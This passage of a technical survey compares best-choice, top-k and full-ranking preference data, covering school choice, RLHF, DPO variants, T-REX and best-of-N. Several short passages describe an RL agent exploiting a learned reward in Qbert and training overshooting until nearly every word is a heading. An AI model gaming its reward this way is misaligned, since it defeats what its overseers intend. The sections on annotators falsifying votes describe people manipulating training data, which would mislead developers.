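Limiting how many schools pupils can list makes honesty risky again. If each pupil may list only two, Ben's honest list is Park and Hill. Both reject him, and he has no school even though Lake has a free seat. He would do better to replace one of his favourites with Lake. Such limits affect many families. Haeringer and Klijn report that New York City assigned more than 90,000 pupils a year to about 500 programmes and allowed each pupil 12 choices. About a quarter used all 12.

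Haeringer and Klijn prove that, even with a limit on how many schools pupils can list, putting the listed schools in their true order never gives a worse result than any other order. If Ben lists Park above Lake and leaves out Hill, a researcher can infer that he prefers Park to Lake, but not that he likes Hill less than either. The usual assumption that a person prefers every option in a top-k list to every unlisted one can therefore be wrong, even when the order within the list is honest.

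Lifting the limit makes it safe to list schools honestly, but families who have learned to list strategically may not change at once, because they may see no benefit in it. Haeringer and Klijn prove that if no family can gain by changing only its own list under a short limit, the same is true of those lists under a longer one.

### What people do in school-choice experiments

In a laboratory study also called *Constrained School Choice*, Calsamiglia, Haeringer and Klijn (2009) had groups of 36 people compete for seats at seven schools. Each person's payment depended on their assigned school, so the researchers knew everyone's true ranking. Some people could list all seven schools and others only three. Everyone had the highest priority at one local school. Anyone left without a school received only the fee for taking part.

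The limit led more people to misreport, mostly by giving one of their three places to a safe school. This made sense if their local school was, for example, their fifth favourite, because an honest list of three might leave them without a seat. People whose local school was among their top three could list those three honestly and be sure of a seat. Under the limit, more people ended up at their local school. With deferred acceptance, it also happened more often that someone missed out on a school they preferred, despite having a stronger claim to it than someone who got in.

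People who could list only three schools were less likely to choose a strategy that could never help them, such as listing schools out of their true order. Calsamiglia and colleagues suggest that the risk of getting no school made people think harder. With a short list, people may therefore deliberately leave out more schools but rank the rest more reliably.

Removing the limit doesn't ensure honest rankings. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026), Freer, Klein and Ortega ran a similar experiment with 324 parents and 216 students, who could gain up to £55 by getting their favourite school. Under deferred acceptance, only 26% of parents and 22% of students ranked the schools truthfully. Confusion about the rules is unlikely to explain most of the misreporting, because 88% of participants passed a comprehension quiz. People who did better on a reasoning test were less likely to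 be truthful.

Earlier experiments with deferred acceptance found truthful rankings in 16% to more than 90% of cases. Differences in what participants knew may explain part of this range. Freer and colleagues told people their priority at each school and how many rivals had it as their top choice, so someone who could see that a school was out of reach had little reason to rank it first.

Under deferred acceptance, most false rankings did not change the person's assignment, and none got anyone a better school. Parents were less likely than students to rank a guaranteed favourite below first place. Two other assignment methods produced similar rates of truthful ranking, but false rankings changed their results more often. One of them, which minimises the sum of the ranks pupils gave their assigned schools, placed parents at their 2.35th choice on average, compared with 2.84th under deferred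 acceptance. However, 6% of misreports under this rank-minimising method got the person a better school.

Designers of a school system may be satisfied with a rule under which most lies are harmless, but a researcher who wants to know what parents value will still get the wrong answer if three-quarters of the rankings are false. The lower ranks are especially doubtful because a pupil who is certain to get into their first choice loses nothing by filling in the rest of the list at random, even if they are not tired and know exactly what they prefer.

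### Estimating preferences from false lists

*Beyond Truth-Telling* (Fack, Grenet and He, 2019) examined how much this matters, using data on 1,590 pupils who applied to 11 high schools in southern Paris. Each pupil could list up to eight schools. Within the district, every school ranked pupils by the same score, which combined their grades with a large bonus for low family income. Assignment therefore worked as if pupils took turns choosing a school, with the highest scorers first.

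A full school's cutoff is the lowest score among the pupils it admitted. The cutoffs changed little from the year before, so pupils could guess which schools would reject them. Almost all pupils who scored above the cutoff of one of the four most selective schools listed that school. Among pupils who scored below it, the share who listed it fell quickly as scores dropped. The pattern remained after Fack and colleagues controlled for distance and exam results, which suggests that some pupils left out schools they wanted but didn't expect to get into.

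The researchers compared two ways of estimating how much pupils valued each school. The first assumes that pupils listed schools honestly, with their favourites first, and liked every unlisted school less than the listed ones. The second assumes only that each pupil was assigned the school they liked most among those they could get into, given their score and the cutoffs. The set of available schools therefore differs from pupil to pupil, and the rest of the list is not used.

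The table shows the estimated number of extra kilometres a typical pupil would travel to attend each of four schools instead of School 1, the least selective in the district.

| School | Pupils who listed it | If lists are honest | If pupils got their best attainable school |
|---|---|---|---|
| School 8 | 39% | 1.59 | 4.46 |
| School 9 | 83% | 6.84 | 7.77 |
| School 10 | 92% | 7.84 | 7.25 |
| School 11 | 80% | 5.35 | 7.28 |

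School 11 had the highest exam results and the highest cutoff, but a fifth of pupils left it off their lists. Treating those omissions as dislike lowers the school's estimated value, measured in distance, by almost two kilometres. Assuming that pupils reported honestly also makes School 8, which has few seats, look much less attractive.

The alternative correctly predicted 38% of the assignments, compared with 22% for the honest reading. It also better predicted the order of the top two schools on each list, although its estimates didn't use that order. A statistical test rejected the honest reading, but the test assumes that the model of pupils' values is correct. As Yan and Yoo's simulations showed for surveys, the wrong noise distribution can make honest rankings look inconsistent. The drop in listings just below the cutoffs is more direct evidence, because it doesn't depend on that model.

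Fack and colleagues also simulated 500 pupils with known values who chose their lists strategically. The pupils could list four of six schools, and only 39% listed their four favourites. Even so, 100% of them, to the nearest percent, got their favourite among the schools that would admit them. One small but popular school had a true value of 1.00. Assuming that pupils listed schools honestly gave an average estimate of −2.08 for it, while assuming that they got their favourite among the schools that would admit them gave 1.05.

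The more accurate method gave less precise estimates. For that school, their standard deviation across the simulations was 0.58, compared with 0.14 for the honest reading. Adding the order of the listed schools hardly reduced this spread. A researcher must therefore choose between a precise estimate that may be far from the truth and a rough one that is right on average. Adding more pupils makes the rough estimate more precise but does not remove the bias in the honest reading.

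Even a list with no limit can mislead. When the simulated pupils could list all six schools but each extra school took a tiny amount of effort, 79% listed their favourites honestly. Treating all the lists as honest still gave the small school an average value of only 0.57, because many pupils had left it out when their chance of admission was too small to justify the effort.

The alternative works only when researchers can tell which schools each pupil could have got into. Pupils also need a fair idea of the cutoffs, or they may leave out a school that would have admitted them. When these conditions hold, one consequential choice from a known set of schools is better evidence of what people value than a long list whose lower entries may never affect the result.

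### Annotators who want to steer a chatbot

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines RLHF training as strategyproof if no annotator can get a chatbot they like better by answering as if they had different values, whatever the other annotators do. A looser version lets each annotator gain at most a small amount, ε, by misreporting. In both versions, annotators choose which values to imitate before they see any responses, so neither covers someone who decides which answers to falsify after seeing the pairs.

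Ordinary reward-model training doesn't meet this standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to evenly chosen pairs ranks responses in the same order as a points system. Suppose the 48 people in Maria's group and the 52 others judge all six pairs of responses. Three people in Maria's group can make B win by choosing A and C over D. This has the same effect as putting D last in a ranking, so splitting a ranking into pairs doesn't prevent burying.

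The three people falsely ranked advice to invent an illness above a good, honest letter, so a reward model trained on their answers could also give somewhat higher scores to dishonest advice on other prompts. If people give only their top choices, a strategic annotator will usually name another response they like fairly well, which does less to misrepresent what they find unacceptable. Full rankings reveal more about what people dislike when people answer honestly, but they also let people pretend to dislike a good response.

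A developer could reduce the incentive to exaggerate by combining answers differently, for example by using the median instead of the average. Suppose five annotators want letters of 100, 120, 150, 200 and 330 words. The average is 180 words, and the person who wants 330 can raise it to 280 by claiming to want 830. The median stays at 150 despite that claim. This method works for a single feature such as length, but the developer must estimate each annotator's preference separately, which takes more answers per person than pooling everyone's comparisons.

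Hired annotators may have little reason to misreport their preferences, since many will never use the finished chatbot and each contributes a small share of the data. The motive is stronger on public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors' votes affect companies' reputations. Hiding the models' names protects the results only if voters can't recognise a model from its writing.

Suppose a model has won half of its 3,000 comparisons, and its supporters add 100 false wins. Its win rate rises from 50% to about 51.6%, while the standard error from ordinary sampling is about 0.9 percentage points. This small change could reorder models that are nearly tied. Because each vote compares two models, people can also vote against a rival whenever it appears, which is a form of burying.

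The evidence from elections and schools bears only indirectly on RLHF, where one person's answers affect responses to many prompts. A laboratory experiment could compare the formats directly. Researchers would set each participant's true ranking by assigning them a payment for every possible response, then pay them according to the response the trained model favoured. They would randomly ask participants for best choices, pairwise comparisons or full rankings. They should measure the loss in average payment as well as the number of false answers, because Freer and colleagues found that most false rankings can be harmless under a well-designed rule.

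## Training experiments on language models

AI developers have tried most of these formats with human annotators. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI showed people four continuations of a text and asked them to pick only the best one. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI used full rankings, which it split into pairs. In 2023, volunteers on the OpenAssistant project ranked several replies to the same message. According to Tang and Feng, most training methods now rely on pairwise comparisons, which may come from people or AI models.

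### How developers collect preferences now

Some developers ask for a single comparison but also ask how much better one response is. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which three to five annotators saw each pair of responses and said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could reject both responses but could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely for small differences.

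Some researchers have an AI model score several responses to each prompt, then keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how an open language model was also trained on pairs with a clear gap in quality, made by matching responses with worse ones. This approach is based on evidence in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) that wide gaps make pairs more useful.

Researchers still collect best choices too. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) present Community Alignment, a Meta dataset in which 3,603 annotators from five countries picked the best of four responses. They say that preference datasets typically show people at most four.

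Analysts often turn such choices back into pairs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) splits 3,144 of Meta's best-of-four choices into three pairs each, 9,432 in all, to check whether people favour responses that agree with them. As with split rankings, the true standard errors are then larger than those the software calculates, by 41% if the four responses are equally good.

A few projects still collect rankings. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had more than 50 annotators rank AI responses to questions about images and videos. Their rankings for about 30,000 questions produced more than 120,000 comparison pairs.

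### Two ways to train on a short list

Tang and Feng's experiment is the most direct comparison of these formats for chatbots. They adapted direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a response's score depends on how much more likely training has made it:

score = β × ln(probability now / probability at the start)

The constant β controls how far the language model moves from its starting point. Ordinary DPO puts the scores of two responses into the Bradley–Terry formula, while Tang and Feng put the scores of all the responses into a formula for best choices or top-k lists.

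Their first formula is Plackett–Luce, which they call the logit model. If the current scores match Maria's weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the training loss is 0.92 for her best choice and 1.61 for her top-2 list. Training lowers the loss by making the listed responses more likely and the others less likely. Among the others, the likelihood falls most for those with high scores. Ziegler and colleagues had used a similar loss for their best-of-four choices.

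The second formula, called Mallows-RMJ, uses only the order of the options. It assumes a central ranking and a number φ between 0 and 1 that sets how noisy the choices are. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of options on the menu that the central ranking places above it. If φ is 0.5 and the central ranking is B, D, A, C, people choose B 53% of the time, D 27%, A 13% and C 7%. When the menu has only two options, they choose the higher-ranked one 67% of the time, however far apart the two are in the central ranking.

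For a top-k list, the loss adds up penalties for comparisons that the current scores get wrong. The next table shows which comparisons count for five responses, numbered from best to worst.

| Answer | Comparisons in the Mallows-RMJ loss, with their weights |
|---|---|
| Best choice | 1 against each of 2, 3, 4 and 5 (weight 1 each) |
| Top-2 list | 1 against 2 (4), then 2 against each of 3, 4 and 5 (1 each) |
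| Top-3 list | 1 against 2 (4), 2 against 3 (3), then 3 against 4 and 5 (1 each) |
| Top-4 list | 1 against 2 (4), 2 against 3 (3), 3 against 4 (2), 4 against 5 (1) |

Tang and Feng smooth each penalty so that it rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the scores become more wrong, which limits the damage from a mistaken label. If the wrong response scores 4 points higher, the DPO loss is 4.02 and produces a large correction, whereas the smoothed penalty is 0.98 and produces almost none. The method also gives more weight to prompts where the language model's next words are predictable, which Tang and Feng take as a sign that preferences are less noisy.

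Mallows-RMJ predicts odd second choices. In the example with φ = 0.5, people who name D first would name A second 57% of the time and B only 14%, although B is at the top of the central ranking. People seem unlikely to choose this way. If the formula trains a better chatbot, it is probably because its loss works well, not because it describes preferences accurately.

### What the longer lists added

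The main experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. The model wrote five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, and a reward model called Skywork ranked them. Tang and Feng then kept different parts of the same rankings. Their pairs consist of the best and worst of the five responses. Their top-4 lists are full rankings, since only one response is left for last place.

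They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 questions, and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems. GPT-4.1-mini compared each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4. The table shows how often the trained models won. The length-controlled figures correct for the tendency of longer answers to win.

| Loss | Data kept | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
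|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallows-RMJ | Best–worst pair | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Mallows-RMJ | Best choice | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows-RMJ | Top-2 list | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |
| Mallows-RMJ | Top-3 list | 52.6% | 41.1% | 37.7% |
| Mallows-RMJ | Full ranking | 51.1% | 39.9% | 37.4% |
| Logit (DPO) | Best–worst pair | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| Logit | Best choice | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
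| Logit | Top-2 list | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |

With the Mallows-RMJ loss, top-2 lists did best on AlpacaEval, and full rankings did no better than best choices alone. But the standard error of each AlpacaEval win rate is about 1.7 percentage points, so the four list lengths may be equally good. On Arena-Hard, the 95% confidence intervals of all five Mallows-RMJ results overlap. With the logit loss, including the second choice did not improve results on AlpacaEval and barely improved them on Arena-Hard.

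The choice of loss mattered more than list length. Switching from DPO to Mallows-RMJ on the same pairs raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.5 points, and moving from pairs to top-2 lists under Mallows-RMJ added another 4.3 points.

Much of the apparent improvement also came from longer answers. Top-2 lists with Mallows-RMJ beat ordinary DPO by 12.8 points before correcting for length and by 0.7 points after. The results also depended on the judge. When GPT-5-mini judged the Arena-Hard answers, the win rate for Mallows-RMJ was 27.4% with pairs, 25.8% with top-2 lists and 25.4% with best choices, again with overlapping intervals.

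Results were similar with three responses per prompt instead of five. The Mallows-RMJ win rate on AlpacaEval was 50.5% for best choices and 49.7% for full rankings. Even the best of three did slightly better than the best–worst pair from five, which suggests that a developer can get most of the benefit by showing people a few responses and asking them to pick the best instead of ranking them all.

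Tang and Feng also report that top-2 lists with about 40% of the prompts match ordinary DPO with all of them. Part of that saving must come from the change of loss, because they compared Mallows-RMJ lists with DPO pairs. Their tests on two other small models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, also mix the effect of the lists with that of the loss. Top-2 lists with Mallows-RMJ won more often than DPO on AlpacaEval for both models, but after correction for length, the lists did worse than DPO for Gemma (55.6% against 58.0%).

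### Why the full ranking did not help

Tang and Feng suggest that lower ranks are harder to judge, and that asking for them therefore adds noise or burdens annotators. This is plausible for people, but their experiment didn't measure human difficulty. The annotator was a reward model that scored each response, and sorting five scores takes no more effort at the bottom than at the top.

A reward model can still misorder two responses with nearly equal scores. If the five scores come from a bell curve, the average gap is 0.67 standard deviations between first and second place and between fourth and fifth, and 0.50 for the two gaps in the middle. The order of the last two responses should then be about as reliable as the order of the first two, unless the reward model is less accurate on bad responses.

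Another possible explanation is the weights in the Mallows-RMJ loss. The loss compares the winner with all four other responses when it uses only a best choice, but compares only adjacent responses when it uses a full ranking. A longer list therefore both adds information and changes which comparisons the language model is trained on. To separate these effects, researchers could keep the comparisons and weights of the full-ranking loss but shuffle the order of the last three responses. If performance didn't fall, the lower ranks had contributed little.

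Splitting rankings into pairs did worst of all. When Tang and Feng ran DPO on the seven pairs implied by each top-2 list, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 38.5%, or 33.0% after correcting for length. Training with the logit loss on the same lists gave a win rate of 47.7%. Lost information can't explain the difference, because these pairs meet the condition for consistent rank-breaking and, when the responses are equally good, lose only about 1% of the information in the list.

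A more likely cause is repetition, since training on the pairs included the top-ranked response to each prompt four times. It also took 11.5 hours, compared with 3.5 for whole lists and 1.5 for single pairs. OpenAI had a similar problem with InstructGPT. When its researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted, learning the training examples too closely to judge new ones well. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

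Zhang, Yu and colleagues kept all the pairs from their rankings but gave larger updates to pairs with a wide gap in predicted value, because they considered neighbouring ranks less certain. Their models did better on most tests of conversation and safety after training than before, but that comparison doesn't show how much the extra pairs contributed.

### Rankings in other training experiments

*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) reports a clearer gain. Its method trains the language model towards a spread of probabilities over a whole set of responses, whereas ordinary DPO puts all the weight on the preferred response in a pair. Llama 3.2-1B averaged 46.2% accuracy across six benchmarks with this method and 43.7% with DPO. But the method also mixes several standards of quality, so the gain may not come entirely from the longer lists.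 The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, which are weak evidence of what people prefer.

Success is easier to measure with robots. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks. After each attempt, GPT-5.6 Luna, an AI model that can interpret images, answered four questions about scenes from the robot's attempts. It either picked the better of two scenes or ranked three, four or five by progress on the task. The table shows the average success rate over five training runs.

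| Feedback after each attempt | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pairwise comparisons | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Four rankings of three | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Four rankings of four | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Four rankings of five | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| True measure of progress | 86% | 100% | 88% |

No format did best on all three tasks, although a ranking of five equally good options contains 5.4 times as much Fisher information as a pairwise comparison. Many of the averages have standard errors of 10 to 20 points, so five runs could easily miss a real advantage. On the door and the button, every format fell far short of training on the true measure (last row), so something other than the number of ranks was limiting the robot, which may also explain why no format consistently did best. The AI model may have misjudged some scenes, or the reward model may have extrapolated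 badly from them.

Katkuri and colleagues also split the rankings into pairs, which did no clear harm in their experiments. For rankings of five on the button task, fitting whole rankings gave 26% success and fitting pairs gave 7%, but the difference was not significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The two methods did about equally well on the other tasks.

Asking for much less feedback probably lowered the success rate. On the drawer task, it was 49% with a single ranking of three after each attempt, compared with 89% with four pairwise comparisons. The rankings used a quarter as many questions and, by the Fisher calculation, contained about 60% as much information. With only five runs, even the 40-point difference in success rates was not statistically significant.

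### Asking how strong a preference is

A developer can ask how much better one response is than another instead of asking about more responses. NVIDIA's dataset allows a close comparison of ratings and comparative judgments, because annotators rated each response on a five-point scale before comparing the two. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of judgment, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. They tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the reward model should score the better of two responses higher.

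| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

The best models from ratings and from comparisons performed about equally well. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format doesn't matter much as long as training uses all the information in the answers. To account for the strength of each preference, they multiplied the loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". An alternative that required larger score gaps for stronger preferences gave 91.5%, no better than ignoring strength. How developers use the extra detail can therefore matter as much as whether they collect it, as in Tang and Feng's experiment.

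Ratings and comparisons largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of a preference and the difference in ratings. Annotators may have felt bound by ratings they had just given, so comparisons made by people who gave no ratings might have matched the ratings less closely. Comparisons revealed some finer distinctions, since annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

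These results also depend on filtering. The researchers used the three most similar answers for each pair, and removed pairs where those three still disagreed widely or averaged out to no preference. This raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. A developer with one unfiltered answer per pair would have noisier information about how strong each preference was.

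The benefit of preference strength also disappeared when Wang and colleagues trained a chatbot with DPO. The chatbot won 52.8% of the time on Arena-Hard when trained without preference strength and 52.9% with the loss weighted by it. Better reward-model scores do not guarantee a better chatbot, and RewardBench checks only which response scores higher, not whether the gap between the scores is the right size.

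Developers may be able to infer how strong a preference is without asking. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times, because people often choose faster when their preference is stronger. The method sorts comparisons from fastest to slowest and assumes that the faster ones involve larger gaps in value. It compares times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's answers, because some people are generally slower.

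Suppose Maria picks B over C in five seconds and D over A in twenty. Write s for the gap between B and C, and t for the gap between D and A. The method treats the two gaps as options in a Plackett–Luce ranking and adds a third option, fixed at zero, in last place:

P = e^s / (e^s + e^t + 1) × e^t / (e^t + 1)

Training on this formula favours values in which both gaps are positive and the first is larger. With only one comparison, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. The ranking therefore comes from pairwise comparisons that Maria has already made, so she doesn't have to rank any responses.

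In tests on simulated people, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. Shuffled response times did not produce this gain, so it depended on the times being informative. Text length and interruptions also affect real response times, so the gain could be smaller with people who read long chatbot responses.

### What an hour of annotation buys

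Human annotators tire and take longer to rank options than Tang and Feng's reward model or Katkuri and colleagues' image model. *Cheems* (2025) reports that professional annotators of Chinese chatbot responses, who could look up facts as they worked, completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. In *MM-RLHF*, image questions that called for long answers took annotators more than eight minutes each on average.

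If annotators spend most of their time reading and checking responses, giving extra detail should add little time. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) measured this for another kind of detail, marking the passages that annotators liked and disliked. Annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses and 455 seconds, or 9% longer, if they also marked passages. An AI model then rewrote each disliked passage, and the original and rewritten versions formed a new training pair. Each annotation produced 10.4 pairs on average instead of one, although nine of those relied on the AI model to improve the text.

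The earlier break-even calculation also favours rankings here. If ranking three equally good responses takes 12 minutes, choosing only the best would have to take less than about seven minutes to give more information per hour. That seems unlikely when annotators must check the facts in all three, though it could happen with short, casual replies.

### When the responses are too similar

Ranking responses beyond the top choice helps little if they barely differ in the quality the developer wants to learn about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four responses to everyday requests. The researchers had written some of the responses to reflect particular values, using two scales that Inglehart developed with Christian Welzel. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from security to self-expression.

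People's choices covered the whole range of both scales, from traditional to secular and from security to self-expression, but 21 language models nearly always gave secular, self-expressive responses in English. When a language model wrote four responses in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional response and 30% included one that emphasised security. If all four responses are secular, someone who wanted a religious one can't show that, even by ranking all four.

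Zhang, Milli and colleagues raised the two shares to 60% and 53% by asking one language model to write all four responses together and make them represent diverse values. They then fine-tuned language models towards each set of values, with an AI judge choosing the preferred responses. Models trained on ordinary responses beat their original versions only about half the time, while those trained on the diverse responses won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. Changing the responses on offer made a far larger difference here than adding ranks did in Tang and Feng's experiment, although the two studies measured different things.

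## Training experiments on ranking the bad options

Annotators can usually find at least one decent response in a set, but someone who teaches a robot by demonstration may do the task badly every time. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods, which infer a goal from demonstrations, look for a reward that makes the demonstrations seem nearly perfect, so a robot that learns from clumsy demonstrations ends up clumsy. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that instead used a ranking of the poor demonstrations and often did far better than the best of them.

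### How T-REX learns from poor attempts

T-REX works as follows.

1. Someone ranks a set of recorded attempts from worst to best. In the Atari video games that Brown and colleagues used, there were 12 attempts per game, which gives 66 pairs.
2. A program repeatedly picks two attempts, cuts a short clip from each, and labels the clip from the higher-ranked attempt as better. This turns 12 recordings into thousands of examples. Some labels are wrong, because a poor attempt can include good moments.
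3. A neural network gives each moment in a clip a reward. The rewards in each clip add up to a total, and the two totals go into the Bradley–Terry formula. Training adjusts the network until the better clips tend to have higher totals.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm plays the game and tries to collect as much of the learned reward as possible. It gets no information about the real score, which the researchers also hid from the reward network.

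The demonstrations came from a game-playing program at early stages of its training. The table compares T-REX with a method that copies the demonstrations.

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Copying | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 15 | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 40 | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −16 | −6 | −21 | −2 |
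| Qbert | 627 | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, although the scores come from the best of three training runs. The Qbert result is the most spectacular but the least convincing, because the learned reward tracked the real score poorly. The program got its points there by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. In Hero, a maze game with several goals, T-REX scored zero.

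Copying only the best demonstration couldn't produce such gains. Suppose a robot's three recorded runs cover one, two and three metres. Copying the longest run gets the robot about three metres at best, and usually less because of copying errors. On its own, that run also fits almost any goal, including a reward of zero for every action. The ranking rules out the zero reward and suggests that faster is better, so the robot can practise going faster than it did in any recording.

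In the Atari games, the copying method used all 12 demonstrations because restricting it to the best ones didn't help. In tests with simulated walking robots, Brown and colleagues had it copy only the best one. With the worst set of demonstrations for the HalfCheetah robot, the best demonstration covered a distance of 12.5, copying it covered 7.7, and T-REX covered 46.9. T-REX failed with the four-legged Ant robot, where it covered 7.3 and the best demonstration covered 54.6.

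The rankings in these tests came from the true scores. When the researchers instead paid online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations, the majority verdict was right for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. In Enduro, where the workers were least accurate, T-REX's score fell from 587 to almost zero.

These results don't compare a full ranking with a best choice, although people often take them as support for ranking bad options. Someone who names the best of 12 attempts also ranks it above the other 11. Those 11 pairs, out of 66, might be enough to suggest that faster is better. A direct test would train T-REX on those 11 pairs alone.

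*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) comes closer to that test. In small grid worlds, a successor to T-REX learned from a full ranking of 20 poor demonstrations. A rival method was told only that a certain share of demonstrations at the top were good and an equal share at the bottom were bad. At 5%, this meant one demonstration at each end, which is equivalent to a best–worst answer. The method with the full ranking did significantly better at every share tested, up to 50%. However, the two methods used different learning algorithms, which may explain part of the difference.

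### Later work on robots

Ranking demonstrations takes human effort, so *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) produces the ranking automatically. Its method, D-REX, trains a program to copy the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of random movement, and assumes that more randomness means worse performance. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) also estimates how much worse each level of randomness makes the performance. Its method beat D-REX by an average of 87.5% on three robot tasks, which suggests that the size of the gaps between poor attempts can be as useful as their order. *TROFI* (2025) learns a reward from a ranking of only some recordings and uses it to label the rest.

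A reward learned from a ranking of poor attempts won't necessarily rate good ones highly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) constructs a dataset for which every reward that best fits the T-REX formula rates the ideal behaviour well below some other behaviour. D-REX also fails on this example because it learns its reward in the same way.

### Language models that learn from wrong answers

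In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) tried a similar idea with language models. They collected AI answers to four kinds of problem, threw out every correct answer, and had AI models judge which of two wrong answers was less wrong. For example, if the shortest route through a network has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than an answer of 11. They then used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on 4,000 of these pairs.

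Training on comparisons between wrong answers, with no correct answers included, raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points. Pairs that ranked a right answer above a wrong one worked better. On the three tasks where Yao and colleagues tested both kinds of data, the best data with right answers added about 13 points, compared with about 6 for the best data with only wrong answers.

It is less clear that the order of the wrong answers caused the improvement. The AI judges ordered them correctly at most 71% of the time, and more accurate orderings did not lead to larger gains in accuracy. Reversing the order would help test this, because any gain that remained could not have come from the order.

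*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses to those of a smaller model, and its average score on eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When the preference was reversed, the score fell to 63.2. The differences are small, but they are in the expected directions.

A larger experiment used responses from two models, both weaker than the one being trained. The starting model averaged 57.2 on 11 tests, and the two weaker models averaged 55.5 and 38.7. Training the starting model to prefer the better model's responses over the other's raised its average to 61.1. With a different pair of small models, the better of which was about as good as the starting model, the average reached 63.4, about the same as the 63.0 from a standard dataset built with much stronger models.

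The same researchers showed that ranking poor options can push training too far. Their goal was more bold headings, and their model began with an average of 5.9 per response. Training it to copy responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, so that nearly every word became a heading. The comparison favored more headings without indicating where to stop, so a developer would also need some good examples or a limit on how far training can change the model.

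### Why errors at the bottom often cost little

The case against ranking bad options starts with how developers use a reward model. In best-of-N sampling, a chatbot writes N responses and sends the user the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose Maria's chatbot is equally likely to write B, D, A or C each time, and their true values are 3, 2, 1 and 0. One reward model ranks them correctly, another swaps the two worst responses, and a third swaps the two best. The table shows the average value of the response the user receives.

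| Responses sampled | Correct order | A and C swapped | B and D swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.56 | 2.19 |
| 16 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 2.01 |

With two samples, both mistakes do equal harm. With 16, the order of A and C affects the outcome only if every sample is A or C, which happens about 15 times in a million. The order of B and D affects almost every user.

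Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-N selects a response with probability proportional to u^(N−1), where u is the share of responses that score below it. With 64 samples, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores, so a reward model's average accuracy is a weak indicator of how well it will select.

RLHF concentrates on high scores in a similar way. In its ideal form, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(score/β), where β controls the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the starting model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, 63% of the trained model's responses come from the starting model's top tenth and only 0.7% from its bottom half.

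*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to compare reward models that make mistakes in different parts of the ranking. When the best responses are in the wrong order, quality collapses as training moves the model further from its starting point. Even when only the top 10% are ranked correctly, quality soon comes close to the best possible. The paper measures quality by how often a response beats one from the starting model, so a mildly bad response and a dangerous one count almost the same if they rank next to each other.

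They then tested the idea with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria that an AI model uses to score responses. Another AI model improved each rubric by comparing two responses and adding criteria that distinguished them. The researchers varied the quality of the two responses being compared. The table gives the rubrics' accuracy on pairs of strong and weak responses, along with the trained model's win rate on medical questions against a stronger model.

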